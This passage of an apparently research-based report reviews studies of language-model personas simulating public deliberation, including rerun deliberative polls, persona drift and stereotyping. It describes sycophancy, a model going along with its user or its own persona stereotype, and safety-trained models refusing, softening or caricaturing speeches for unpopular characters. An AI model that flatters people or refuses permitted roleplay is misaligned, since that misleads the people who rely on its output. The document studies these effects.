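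It is unclear whether this continues in today's far more capable models. One reason for doubt is that in the debates Jang and colleagues ran, most of the six newer models reached nearly the same positions even when the speakers couldn't hear one another.

### Does the persona fade?

One proposed explanation of drift is that the short description of the bus driver has less and less effect on what the model writes as the transcript grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, and suggests that models' tendency to give agreeable answers may make it worse.

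A persona can lose its manner as well as its opinions. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed sarcastic and cold personas for 100 turns. The sarcastic ones became less hostile and the cold ones warmer, each moving toward its underlying model's usual style. A simulated opponent of the shelter who starts out rude might become polite over a long meeting, even if he never changes his vote.

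But gradual fading doesn't explain the partisan debates very well. Taubenfeld's program sent the life story again at every turn, and the largest change came in the first round, when the transcript was still very short. Brockers and colleagues also found that most of the change happened within one or two exchanges. The persona may be weak from the start, strong enough to make the model answer the opening survey as a partisan but not to keep it arguing like one for long. If so, shortening the meeting wouldn't protect the council much.

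### Convergence on the truth

A more favorable explanation is that simulated speakers give up their opinions because the opinions are false. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, found something like this on 15 questions with known answers, such as whether global warming is a hoax. Ten simulated people with different politics, jobs and starting beliefs wrote short posts and read one another's, two at a time, for 100 steps. The researchers scored each opinion from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

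When the group discussed a false claim, its average opinion started at 0 and ended at −1.33. Even when all ten speakers began by strongly believing that global warming was a hoax, they ended at about −1.3. A real group of convinced climate sceptics would probably not change its mind so quickly.

On questions with a settled answer, the truth and the model's default view are nearly always the same. When Chuang and colleagues asked the model for its opinion with no persona and no discussion, it also leaned toward the truth. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the simulated speakers moved toward the truth or toward the model's default view, and they acknowledge that they didn't test questions without a settled answer.

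The researchers' own results give one reason to doubt that the truth attracted the speakers. If it did, speakers should accept true claims about as readily as they reject false ones. But when the claim was true, the average opinion rose only to +0.52. When all ten speakers began by denying that global warming is real, their average moved only from −2 to −1.2. The researchers suspect that developers train models harder to rebut falsehoods than to endorse truths, which would make this asymmetry a disposition of the model.

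The fine-tuning experiments are stronger evidence because they change the model's default opinion without changing the facts. After Taubenfeld's team trained the model on Republican answers, its speakers took climate change less seriously. Brockers and colleagues also included questions with no correct answer, such as whether Bach was a greater composer than Stravinsky or whether pizza is better than sushi. Speakers still tended toward a common position, though usually a milder one than on scientific questions.

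The truth can explain agreement in only some cases. If the bus driver wrongly believes that crime rises near every shelter, correcting him may serve the same purpose as a good briefing, although real people often resist correction. But whether the town should accept some extra noise to keep forty people off the street isn't a factual question, so the truth can't explain why all six residents would come to agree on it.

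An organiser can make speakers more stubborn. Chuang and colleagues told some of their simulated speakers to believe only information that supported their views and to dismiss everything else. On the false claims, this roughly doubled the spread of final opinions, from 0.60 to 1.24. But the organiser is then deciding how easily people change their minds, which is one of the things a council would run the simulation to find out.

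### Compromise, caution and the order of speaking

A model's tendency to agree or disagree can also influence a discussion, whatever its opinion on the topic. Brockers and colleagues found that some models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. This tendency was strong in Llama 3.1, while Qwen 2.5 leaned toward disagreeing and the two most capable models had almost no bias either way. With a model like Llama, the council's result might depend on whether it asked if the shelter should open or if it should not.

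Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, looked for such habits without using personas. Eighteen copies of a model began with assigned opinions on whether a project should get full, partial or no funding. Random pairs then exchanged opinions 90 times. When the project was called only "Thing A" and the copies of Llama 3 started out evenly split, 97% of them ended up favouring partial funding, typically justifying it as a fair compromise. Among copies of Mistral, 91% ended up favouring no funding or refusing to name an amount.

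He then replaced "Thing A" with "destructive bombs". Many copies now raised ethical objections, and support for funding generally fell. But with the same even split at the start, 66% of the Llama copies still ended up favouring partial funding for the bombs. When every copy began in favour of full funding, 77% of the Mistral copies still supported it at the end, compared with 6% of the Llama copies. Copies that already agreed with each other often kept their position. When the copies had to choose from a fixed list of answers, the ethical objections no longer visibly affected the result.

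The model's moral views don't fully determine where a simulated debate ends, because the model's habit of compromising can override them. That habit also gives influence to whoever sets the opening positions. If one side of the shelter debate asks for forty beds and the other for none, a model that tends to split the difference may settle on twenty. An official who wants forty could have the supporters ask for eighty.

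Having several models debate might avoid the habits of any one model. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) tried this in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they already considered outdated. The models, which had no personas, had to decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday quarrels posted on Reddit. The researchers chose the quarrels that human commenters disagreed about most. In one, a woman was annoyed that her partner had accepted thanks for a dinner paid for from their joint account.

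When two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT changed its verdict in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of cases. GPT appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, while the other two emphasized empathy and constructive dialogue more. The values the models cited tended to shift along with their verdicts. Among pairs that initially disagreed, the overlap in cited values grew by 30% to 60% if they reached agreement, but by only 6% to 17% if they didn't. After changing a verdict, Claude and Gemini often appealed to personal liberty, as GPT had.

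Under these rules, when different models debated each other, the one that changed its verdict least often had the most influence. But how readily a model changed its verdict depended on the format. When the models spoke in turn, GPT usually adopted Claude's verdict if Claude spoke first, and about 90% of those debates ended in one round. When GPT spoke first, only about 40% ended in one round. In debates between all three models, GPT led the group to a verdict of "not at fault" in more than 70% of the quarrels when it spoke first and Claude last, but not when Claude spoke second.

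The instructions also affected the results. The original instructions told the models to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to agree. When the researchers asked them to give agreement more weight, GPT changed its verdict about five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. But agreement between GPT and Claude rose only from 90.6% to 93.8%, partly because two models answering at the same time sometimes swapped verdicts and still disagreed.

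## Real deliberative polls rerun with language models

Most simulated debates have no human counterpart, so researchers can't compare where the speakers end up with where real people would have ended up under similar conditions. Two studies from 2026 make that comparison possible by rerunning well-documented deliberative polls with language models in place of the participants. One reruns the South Korean poll on nuclear reactors, and the other America in One Room, a 2019 poll on five national issues. No model behaved like the people in either poll, although some of the American numbers are weaker evidence than they appear.

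### Where the simulated Koreans started

Jang and colleagues, at KAIST and Seoul National University, began with an ordinary survey, because a simulated public's final opinions will probably be wrong if its initial ones are. They took 640 fictional Koreans from a public collection, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answered eight questions as each of them, choosing between two policies each time. The researchers compared the answers with two national surveys of roughly 3,000 people each.

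The simulated answers differed from the real ones by 29 percentage points for the average demographic group. The simulated people often agreed with one another too much. On housing, 53% of real respondents preferred easing the income limits on home loans over giving young families priority for new homes, compared with 98% of simulated ones. On help for families, 56% of real respondents preferred tax breaks over cash, compared with 11% of simulated ones.

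The model also did only about as well as guessing when predicting which groups would like a policy more than others. It got 49 of 110 comparisons right, reversed 51 and produced ties in the other 10. None of the other five models got more than half right.

To measure flattening, the researchers used three of the original survey questions, which ask for a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time, while two simulated people did so 46% to 47% of the time.

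Removing the personas made the answers somewhat worse. With no persona, the average gap on the eight questions was 41 points. Four demographic details reduced it to 30, and adding a full background story left it nearly unchanged at 31. Answers to some questions changed much more than these averages suggest. When asked how to respond to the climate crisis, the model with no persona almost always put renewable energy ahead of preparing for floods and heat waves. With full personas, it put the preparations first 97% of the time. Only 70% of the real respondents did, so the personas had overcorrected the model's answers.

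### Three speeches to an empty room

For the debates, the researchers put three supporters of each position in a room and used the procedure of the 2024 partisan debates. The results looked like deliberation. By the third round, 94% of speeches responded to a specific earlier point, based on transcript scoring by two other language models. Between 35% and 50% of the participants changed sides, and a clear majority formed on six of the seven questions with evenly split rooms.

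Jang and colleagues then checked whether the participants had persuaded one another. In a *sealed monologue*, a simulated participant speaks three times, as usual, and answers the same private surveys, but sees only its own earlier speeches. If the others had changed the bus driver's mind about the shelter in the debate, he should mostly keep his opinion in the monologue.

Support was nearly the same after a debate as after monologues. With GPT-6-sol, an average of 5.70 of the six participants favoured easier home loans after a debate and 5.55 after monologues. On climate strategy, the figures were 5.95 and 6.00. In five of the six models, the average difference across all questions was reliably less than half a participant.

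Some of this agreement was easy to achieve, because on five of the seven questions nearly everyone ended up on one side in both conditions. The best test is whether tougher environmental enforcement should come before voluntary efforts, the only question on which GPT-6-sol's personas were closely divided beforehand. On that question, an average of 2.50 participants favoured enforcement after a debate and 1.95 after monologues. Individual rooms differed more than these averages do. Hearing other participants therefore had some effect, mostly where the model had no strong default answer, but it wasn't the main reason participants changed sides.

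A likelier reason is that the program never reminded participants of the side they had chosen in the opening survey. Suppose the bus driver opposes the shelter in that survey. When his turn to speak comes, the model isn't given his answer, so it writes whatever it would normally write for a 71-year-old bus driver, which may be a speech in favour. The next survey includes this speech, and his answer matches it. He is then counted as having changed his mind, although nobody gave him a reason to.

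The researchers tested this by adding one line to the first speaking turn, telling each participant which side it supported. With GPT-6-sol, the share changing sides fell from about half to 1% or less. With the other models, it fell to between 1% and 27%. Participants were following their own speeches. In a separate run, 47% changed sides again when the program hid their own speeches from the survey, while hiding the speeches of someone on the same side had no effect.

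An organiser who leaves out the extra line will see half the simulated residents abandon their opinions for no good reason, but adding it makes some models produce residents whom no argument can move. The opinion changes without the line also cast some doubt on the partisan debates, which kept the speakers' survey answers out of the conversation too, although the life stories in those debates did state each speaker's political positions.

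Speakers did not always drift toward the model's default view. With no persona, GPT-6-sol nearly always favoured renewable energy over flood defences, yet its debates ended almost unanimously for flood defences. It also always chose solar and wind over recycling technology, but an average of only 1.5 of the six participants favoured solar and wind at the end of a debate. The groups moved toward the answer that most of the personas had given in the survey. The results still bear the model's imprint, since the real public was much more evenly split, but that imprint seems to come from how the model represents Korean opinion rather than from the answers it gives without a persona.

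### The reactor poll

The real 2017 poll involved much more than three rounds of short speeches. According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, the 471 citizens had 33 days to study the question, with a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures. They then met for three days to hear both sides and discuss the issues in groups of nine or ten. Of these citizens, 59.5% finally voted to finish the two reactors, which were 28.8% complete.

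Jang and colleagues created 498 simulated participants for each of six models, using the age, sex, province, occupation and political party in records from the poll's first survey. They picked records whose mix of opinions matched the panel's, but in the main version they didn't tell the model what each person had answered. The participants read a short summary of each side's case and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, leaving out anyone undecided.

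| | Before information | After information | After debate | After sealed monologue | After debate, told the real person's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
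| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the citizens' panel recommended. GPT-4.1-mini's result was close to a tie, but about 10 points from the panel's. The models started 60 points apart and finished within 19 points of one another.

When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points in the first survey, the models usually identified which group supported the reactors more, getting 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons right. They did far better here than on the eight policy questions, perhaps because these profiles included political party. They were much worse at estimating how much each group supported the reactors, with average errors of 10 to 32 points.

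Discussion made little difference here as well. For all six models, the final results from sealed monologues were within 9 points of those from debates, and for four of them the monologue results were closer to the real panel's.

Telling participants how the real person had first answered brought five of the six models to a majority for resuming, as the last column shows. But the participants mostly just copied that answer. Of those who had picked a different side after reading the summaries, between 88% and 100% ended on the side they were told the real person had taken.

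### What the flat line hides

The real panel's figures hardly change because they leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel in the first survey to 3.3% in the last. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) shows the number of undecided people falling from about 130 to about 13 during the three-day meeting alone. The head of the commission that ran the poll said support for resuming grew in every age group, especially among people in their twenties and thirties (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*).

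So the simulation failed to reproduce a public that was making up its mind. Jang and colleagues also offered their simulated participants an undecided option, which between 11% and 67% chose at the start, depending on the model. After the debate, between 13% and 29% of the answers would have had to change to match the panel's final split between resuming, halting and undecided.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, as the researchers acknowledge. The simulated participants had no experts to question, no moderators and no month of preparation. (The real discussions had limits too: according to Participedia, many citizens complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people.)

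A more specific worry is that the two summaries may not be equally persuasive, though they are about the same length. Reading them reduced support for the reactors in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points. The case for halting ends with the verdict that the long-term risk exceeds the sunk cost, while the case for resuming ends with a point about air pollution and gives no such verdict. The real citizens read much longer chapters that the two camps had written. Nobody gave the short summaries to human readers, so some of the move toward halting could come from the text rather than the models. The summaries can't explain the starting opinions, though, because the participants hadn't read them yet.

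Another possible explanation is that the citizens treated South Korea's long-term use of nuclear power and the fate of these two reactors as separate questions, which a model might not do. Although 53.2% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run, most of the panel voted to finish the reactors. Many seem to have disliked nuclear power but still not wanted to abandon a half-built plant. A model with the same general dislike might make its participants vote to halt construction.

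### Whose argument, and did the models know the answer?

Jang and colleagues tested how participants treat one another's arguments by giving each a statement against its current position and changing only the label that identified the speaker. With GPT-6-sol, 18% of participants switched sides when the statement was attributed to another participant, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 75% when it had no label. When the statement was attributed to the participant itself, as something it had said in its last turn, 93% switched.

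In all six models, an argument from another participant was less effective than the same argument with no source, and in five it was the least effective of all. This makes the models poor stand-ins for people who are supposed to weigh arguments on their merits. Still, nobody ran the test on humans, who also tend to discount strangers. The 93% probably isn't the result of persuasion. If a model is told that it has just spoken for halting the reactors, the consistent way to continue is to support halting them. The researchers say they can't distinguish this consistency from other explanations, such as participants reading their earlier statements as instructions.

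Another problem with rerunning a famous poll is that the model may have memorized the result. When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly identified the panel's recommendation to resume construction. Yet their simulated participants did not reach the same conclusion.

The researchers repeated the simulation with an invented plant called Garam, though the summaries still mentioned Fukushima, a well-known Korean earthquake and the exact costs, so the disguise was thin. No model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved much further away. Post-debate support for resuming fell from 45.0% to 18.7% with GPT-6-luna and from 36.9% to 20.3% with Claude-Haiku-5.5. The real name may have made some models look more accurate than they were. This matters for the town council because no model can have learned the result of the night shelter vote.

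### America in One Room

The American poll is a good test of how deliberation changes people's views of their opponents. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how 526 registered voters gathered in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, with trained moderators, and questioned competing experts. Republican support for taking fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and supporters of the two parties came to dislike each other much less. A control group of 844 people, who only filled in the surveys, changed very little.

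In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave a language model 13 facts about each voter, such as party, age, income and housing. The model answered a survey question as that voter, on a scale from 0 to 10. It then answered the question again with briefing material in its instructions, without seeing its first answer. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for all 526 voters, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 also answered 20 questions, but for only 100 voters.

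Five of the questions asked how much the voter agreed with statements about "those people", meaning the opposing party. Agreeing with most of these statements indicates hostility. On average, the real voters' scores fell by 0.21 after the weekend. GPT-5.1's rose by 0.50, so its simulated voters became more hostile after reading balanced material. Scores fell by 1.36 with Gemini, 1.04 with Claude and 1.42 with Llama, and hardly changed with DeepSeek (+0.02).

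GPT-5.1's simulated Democrats, Republicans and independents all became more hostile, so the rise wasn't a bias against one party. On policy questions, its average change was very close to the real voters', though it still moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 proposals. A check on policy opinions alone could therefore have missed the rise in hostility.

As in the Korean poll, the human voters' average change was small because individual changes up and down largely cancelled out. Each voter's answers about the other party moved by about two points on average, in one direction or the other. DeepSeek's simulated voters moved by less than one point 97% of the time.

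### Self-sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to go along with what its user seems to want. Wali and Tayyab call the behaviour they found *self-sycophancy*, meaning that the model goes along with its own stereotype of the persona instead of using the information it has just received. If the model stereotypes Republicans as despising Democrats, a briefing full of party politics may bring out that stereotype, even if the briefing is balanced. In the report's terms, the caricature gets stronger when new information arrives.

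Wali and Tayyab's best evidence comes from rewriting the five statements to name either the other party or the voter's own party, leaving out independents. After the briefing, GPT-5.1's voters agreed more with statements about their opponents (+0.24) and less with those about their own party (−1.09). Gemini's voters agreed less with statements about their opponents (−0.34) and more with those about their own party (+0.42). They conclude that GPT-5.1 follows a stereotype of hostility toward opponents, and Gemini a stereotype of loyalty to one's own side.

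The explanation fits GPT-5.1 better than Gemini. Gemini's personas agreed more that their own party doesn't know enough or isn't thinking clearly, which is hard to explain as loyalty. Wali and Tayyab also removed the party from Gemini's personas, and about two-thirds of the original effect remained. A model can guess a persona's party from other details, but the effect of a party stereotype should weaken more than that when the party isn't stated. They acknowledge that outward behaviour can't show what happens inside the model, so self-sycophancy is best read as a name for a pattern of behaviour.

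### Checking the American numbers

One of the five statements, that the other side has good reasons but there are better ones against them, is favourable to that side. The published average nevertheless counts agreement with it as hostility. Reverse-scoring that item changes the comparison considerably.

| Change in agreement after the briefing or weekend | Real voters | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
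|---|---|---|---|
| They just don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe some things that aren't true | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They are looking out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| They have good reasons (favourable) | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Published average | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
| Average with the favourable item reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

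The real voters softened by about three times the published figure. Gemini therefore exaggerated their change by a factor of about 2, not 6.5, and Claude and Llama probably exaggerated it less than first calculated too. GPT-5.1 still moved in the opposite direction from the voters.

The phrase "those people" is also ambiguous. Context made its meaning clear in the original survey, but the model received each question separately, and an independent has no obvious opposing party. When the researchers named the party, Gemini's fall shrank from about 1.5 points to 0.34 among Democrats and Republicans, so most of its apparent overreaction depended on the vague wording. GPT-5.1's rise also shrank, from about 0.39 to 0.24.

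Wali and Tayyab also replaced the political briefings with articles about the history of pasta, gardening and chess. Scores fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, even though these articles should not have affected anyone's view of the other party. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that political content triggers the difference between the two models. But it also means that almost any text placed before the question can change the models' answers more than a weekend of deliberation changed people's.

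If adding any text produces a change of −0.75, the political content accounts for only the rest. For Gemini, the rest is −1.36 + 0.75, or −0.61, which is almost the same as the real voters' corrected change. For GPT-5.1, it is 0.50 + 0.75, or +1.25, which is a larger reversal than before. This subtraction is rough because the two effects may not simply add up and the published averages still include the wrongly scored item. But it shows that how well Gemini appears to match the voters depends heavily on the baseline used.

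The treatments also differed, since the real voters spent a weekend talking and the models mostly read. Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier deliberative polls separated information from discussion, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all, and that information alone can harden partisans' views. They expected dislike to fall because people met as equals and worked together on questions for the experts, whereas a persona that reads a briefing doesn't meet anybody. In the organisers' own summary, *America in One Room*, 95% of participants agreed that they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves.

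The poll had no group that only read the briefing, so its data can't show how reading alone would have affected voters. They might have kept their views, in which case DeepSeek would look like the most accurate model rather than the most rigid. Their views might even have hardened a little, as those of GPT-5.1's simulated voters did. Wali and Tayyab doubt this, citing a study of 10,100 people and 52 issues that found almost no cases of corrective information backfiring.

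In an exploratory test, Wali and Tayyab added written comments from other simulated participants, which made the exercise somewhat like a discussion. GPT-5.1's rise in hostility shrank from 0.50 to 0.17, closer to the human result, but Gemini's exaggeration of that result nearly tripled.

### After the doubts

The strongest results don't depend on people and models having gone through the same process. In the Korean survey, both only answered questions, and the simulated public still misrepresented what people thought, how much they disagreed and which groups differed. Before reading anything about the reactors, six models simulating the same kinds of people put support at levels from 29% to 89%. Those differences come from the models. The sealed monologues also show, without a human baseline, that most changes of side in those debates didn't require anyone else's arguments.

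The evidence that models respond to information differently from people is weaker. GPT-5.1's rising hostility remains under the corrected scoring and clearer wording, but it still needs to be compared with the responses of people who only read the briefing. A fairer experiment would randomly assign residents to read a briefing, to read it and write three statements alone, or to read it and talk with each other, and then put simulated residents through the same three conditions.

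Better simulations might come closer to the real results. The Korean reactor profiles contained five facts and the American ones 13, far less information than the two-hour interviews that worked best in Park's study. Leike proposed training a model on records of deliberation, but neither team did this. Where they could, both teams also turned off the models' ability to reason at length before answering, and the American answers consisted of a single number. When Wali and Tayyab asked Gemini to reason first, its simulated voters no longer moved in the wrong direction on any of the five statements, but they still moved much too far.

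Wali and Tayyab recommend running a small real poll first and using it to correct the simulation. If a model exaggerates, an organiser could scale its changes down. This would be hard because, in their own data, the correction differs from question to question. To match the real voters, Gemini's change would have to be multiplied by about 0.43 for "not thinking clearly", by 0.13 for "believe some things that aren't true" and by 0.01 for "don't know enough". No positive number works for "looking out for their own interests", because Gemini moved in the opposite direction from the real voters. The council would have to ask real residents each question before it could calculate the correction for that question.

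## Can a safety-trained model speak for people it was trained to disagree with?

A council can adjust for how strongly simulated residents express an opinion only if they express it at all. Safety training may prevent them from expressing some opinions, because it can affect everything the model writes, including a character's words. A model that learns not to write contemptuous sentences about homeless people may also avoid writing them for a bus driver who despises homeless people.

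### Five ways to distort a speech

Suppose the real bus driver would have told the meeting: "Those men drink and shout half the night. I had them on my bus for thirty years. My granddaughter walks past that door every morning, and I don't want them there. If you need beds, use the old depot by the ring road." A model could distort this speech in at least five ways.

| Distortion | What the simulated bus driver says |
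|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't write a speech that portrays homeless people negatively." |
| Softening | "I'd just like us to think about the lighting near the school gate." |
| Disclaimers | "I'm worried for my granddaughter, though most homeless people are peaceful and everyone deserves a safe place to sleep." |
| Weak argument | "I don't want them there. I've never liked change." |
| Cartoon | "Scum, the lot of them! Lock them up!" |

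All five versions leave out his one practical suggestion, the depot. A refusal is easy to notice, but the weak argument is probably the hardest to spot, because he still firmly opposes the shelter and just loses the debate to the other residents. The cartoon version is more hostile than he is, so an official who checked only whether the model allows hostile speech would find nothing wrong.

A model given a two-line persona might write a feeble speech for anybody. To tell whether safety training is the cause, researchers need to compare speeches for characters the training disfavours with speeches for characters it doesn't.

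### Eight hundred fictional characters

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with fictional characters. Its benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels are moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*; flawed but good characters; egoists, who put themselves first without necessarily wishing anyone harm; and villains, such as the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon. Each model received a character's profile, a scene, and instructions to play the part as an expert actor.

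Language models then marked the performances. They listed each place where the character's words, actions or thoughts didn't fit the profile, and rated its severity from 1 to 5. If *D* is the total severity, *M* the severity of the worst lapse and *T* the number of times the character speaks, the score is

5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*.

The last term compensates characters who speak more often and so have more chances to slip.

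One of the villains, Maeve, is a scheming queen who tries to seduce a rival king to get into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match in which Maeve gave away vital information (severity 5) and snarled with rage (severity 3). If she spoke six times, her score would be 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. The model made her cruder rather than nicer, which is the cartoon distortion. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression.

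| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Models did worst on traits such as "manipulative", "deceitful" and "cruel". The average penalty was 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones.

A model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it played villains. GLM-4.6 played them best of 18 models but ranked only tenth on Arena, a leaderboard for general chatbot quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 tied for first on Arena but ranked fourth and fourteenth at playing villains.

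Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and point out that Claude models, which are known for it, ranked low. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the bottom two places, and the researchers didn't test any model before and after its safety training. Another possible explanation is that models have had less practice with villains, who make up only 2.6% of the characters in the larger collection behind the benchmark. That doesn't explain the drop for egoists, who are more common in that collection than paragons (27.5% against 23.6%).

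The loss is also modest. With the same number of speeches, the 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains is roughly the deduction for one extra minor lapse per character. The judges were language models too, so they may share some of the actors' ideas about how a villain behaves.

Most people with unpopular opinions are nothing like Joffrey. A resident who wants the shelter built somewhere else is closer to the egoists, which is worrying because the largest drop comes at that level. But the benchmark's egoists are often manipulative as well as selfish, while the resident may be honest. The standard for a good performance also differs. A villain is supposed to look bad to the audience, but a strict believer or an opponent of immigration usually thinks of themselves as decent, and a faithful speech has to show why. The villain results are evidence that models play some characters worse than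 others, but the council can't use them to estimate how much of the bus driver's case a model would leave out.

### People who don't fit their group

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, described a person to seven language models, all now very old, by giving a group, such as political liberals, and an opinion taken from real surveys. Some personas were "incongruous", meaning that members of the group are less likely than other people to hold that opinion, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. The models wrote statements the person would agree with, and GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported.

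The models took the persona's side 9.7 percentage points less often when the persona was incongruous, meaning that it held an opinion unusual for its group. On political issues, the rate fell from 92.5% to 75.9%, even though the instructions stated the persona's opinion. Such people are common. In the survey data, 44.5% of Americans who identified as liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

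This looks more like stereotyping than censorship. Liu and colleagues also found evidence that models can argue for opinions they don't share. They asked each model the original survey questions and checked whether it argued better for the side it had chosen. It did so only 51.5% of the time, barely above chance.

Models tuned with human feedback also kept to the assigned opinion more often than models trained only on example answers (90.3% against 81.1%), though the two groups' training data differed too. The tuned models improved most on opinions associated with liberals and women, but their statements were less varied. A tuned model will therefore usually argue for a position stated in its persona, but it may rely on a narrow set of arguments. For example, a simulated bus driver might still vote as his persona specifies but leave out reasons that come from working at the depot.

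The stereotyping hasn't gone away. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones.

### When the model has to guess the opinion

Most personas don't state an opinion on the question under discussion, so the model has to infer it. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 people from the World Values Survey and 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. One man born in the 1970s had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The model, answering as him, strongly disagreed and explained that he valued education equally for both "despite past societal norms favoring boys".

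One wrong guess is weak evidence, since many men with the same background would disagree with the statement. Stronger evidence is that on half the questions, the models argued for the same side whatever the person's background. They could produce opposing arguments on every question about religion, but on only 15% of those about politics. Yu and colleagues attribute the fixed viewpoints to training with human feedback, but they didn't test models without it. The fixed viewpoints also weren't always progressive. The models consistently agreed that being a housewife is as fulfilling as paid work, and that governments should be allowed to film people in public places.

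*Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (2025) compared simulated people's initial reluctance to be vaccinated with real survey data. It found that some models came fairly close, while two seemed biased towards accepting vaccines, possibly because of their training data.

The evidence of a learned taboo is clearer for prejudice. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) showed people and eleven language models short descriptions of invented people and asked for a judgement, such as how likely they would be to invite an applicant to view a flat. They varied one detail at a time, which let them measure prejudice without asking about it directly. On a five-point scale, German participants rated trans women 0.21 points lower than cisgender men. The base version of Llama 70B came close to this, rating them 0.18 points lower, but the tuned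 version rated them 0.05 points higher. Other model families didn't show such a clear reversal.

Some models also rated Syrians as more socially acceptable than Poles or Ukrainians, while the human participants were biased against people from mainly Muslim countries. But familiar stereotypes returned when the models wrote freely or answered ambiguous questions. Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger the polite behaviour that models learned in training. They used no personas, so these are the models' default judgements. If simulated residents behave the same way, the council could get a discussion in which stereotypes still influence what the characters assume, but nobody says anything openly prejudiced that the others could answer.

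A model may also attribute an unpopular opinion to the wrong people. *Necessary for What?* (2026) examined the belief that American ancestry is important for being truly American. In the survey, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely to hold this belief than those of English origin. Six of eleven models reversed this pattern. They included the exclusionary view in their simulated public, but mostly in the English-origin group, where a reader would expect to find it.

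Giving the model more facts about a person may not solve this. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated Europeans from 31 facts each, including 21 answers about personal values. They then asked about subjects such as immigration, religion and obedience to authority. The simulated answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the typical answer for someone with that profile, but only 0.26 to 0.28 with the real person's answer. The models also relied heavily on whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question. So if a man says he values understanding different people but wants less immigration, a model would probably predict that he welcomes immigrants, even if no taboo kept it from expressing his actual view.

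### The Assistant Axis

Even a model that starts with the right opinion has to stay in character. Researchers can represent a model's internal activity at any moment as a long list of numbers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles and also as the default assistant. They averaged the activity for each role, then subtracted the average across all roles from the default assistant's average. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

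If *h* is the model's activity while it writes a speech and *v* is this direction, the model's position is *h* · *v*, calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A high number means the activity resembles the default assistant's. In all three models, roles differed mainly in how close they were to the assistant.

A model has to move much further from its usual assistant character to play a furious neighbour at the shelter meeting than to play the facilitator. In Qwen 3 32B, the moderator and the facilitator were among the roles most similar to the default assistant. In the other two models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the zealot, the fool and the narcissist were among the least similar.

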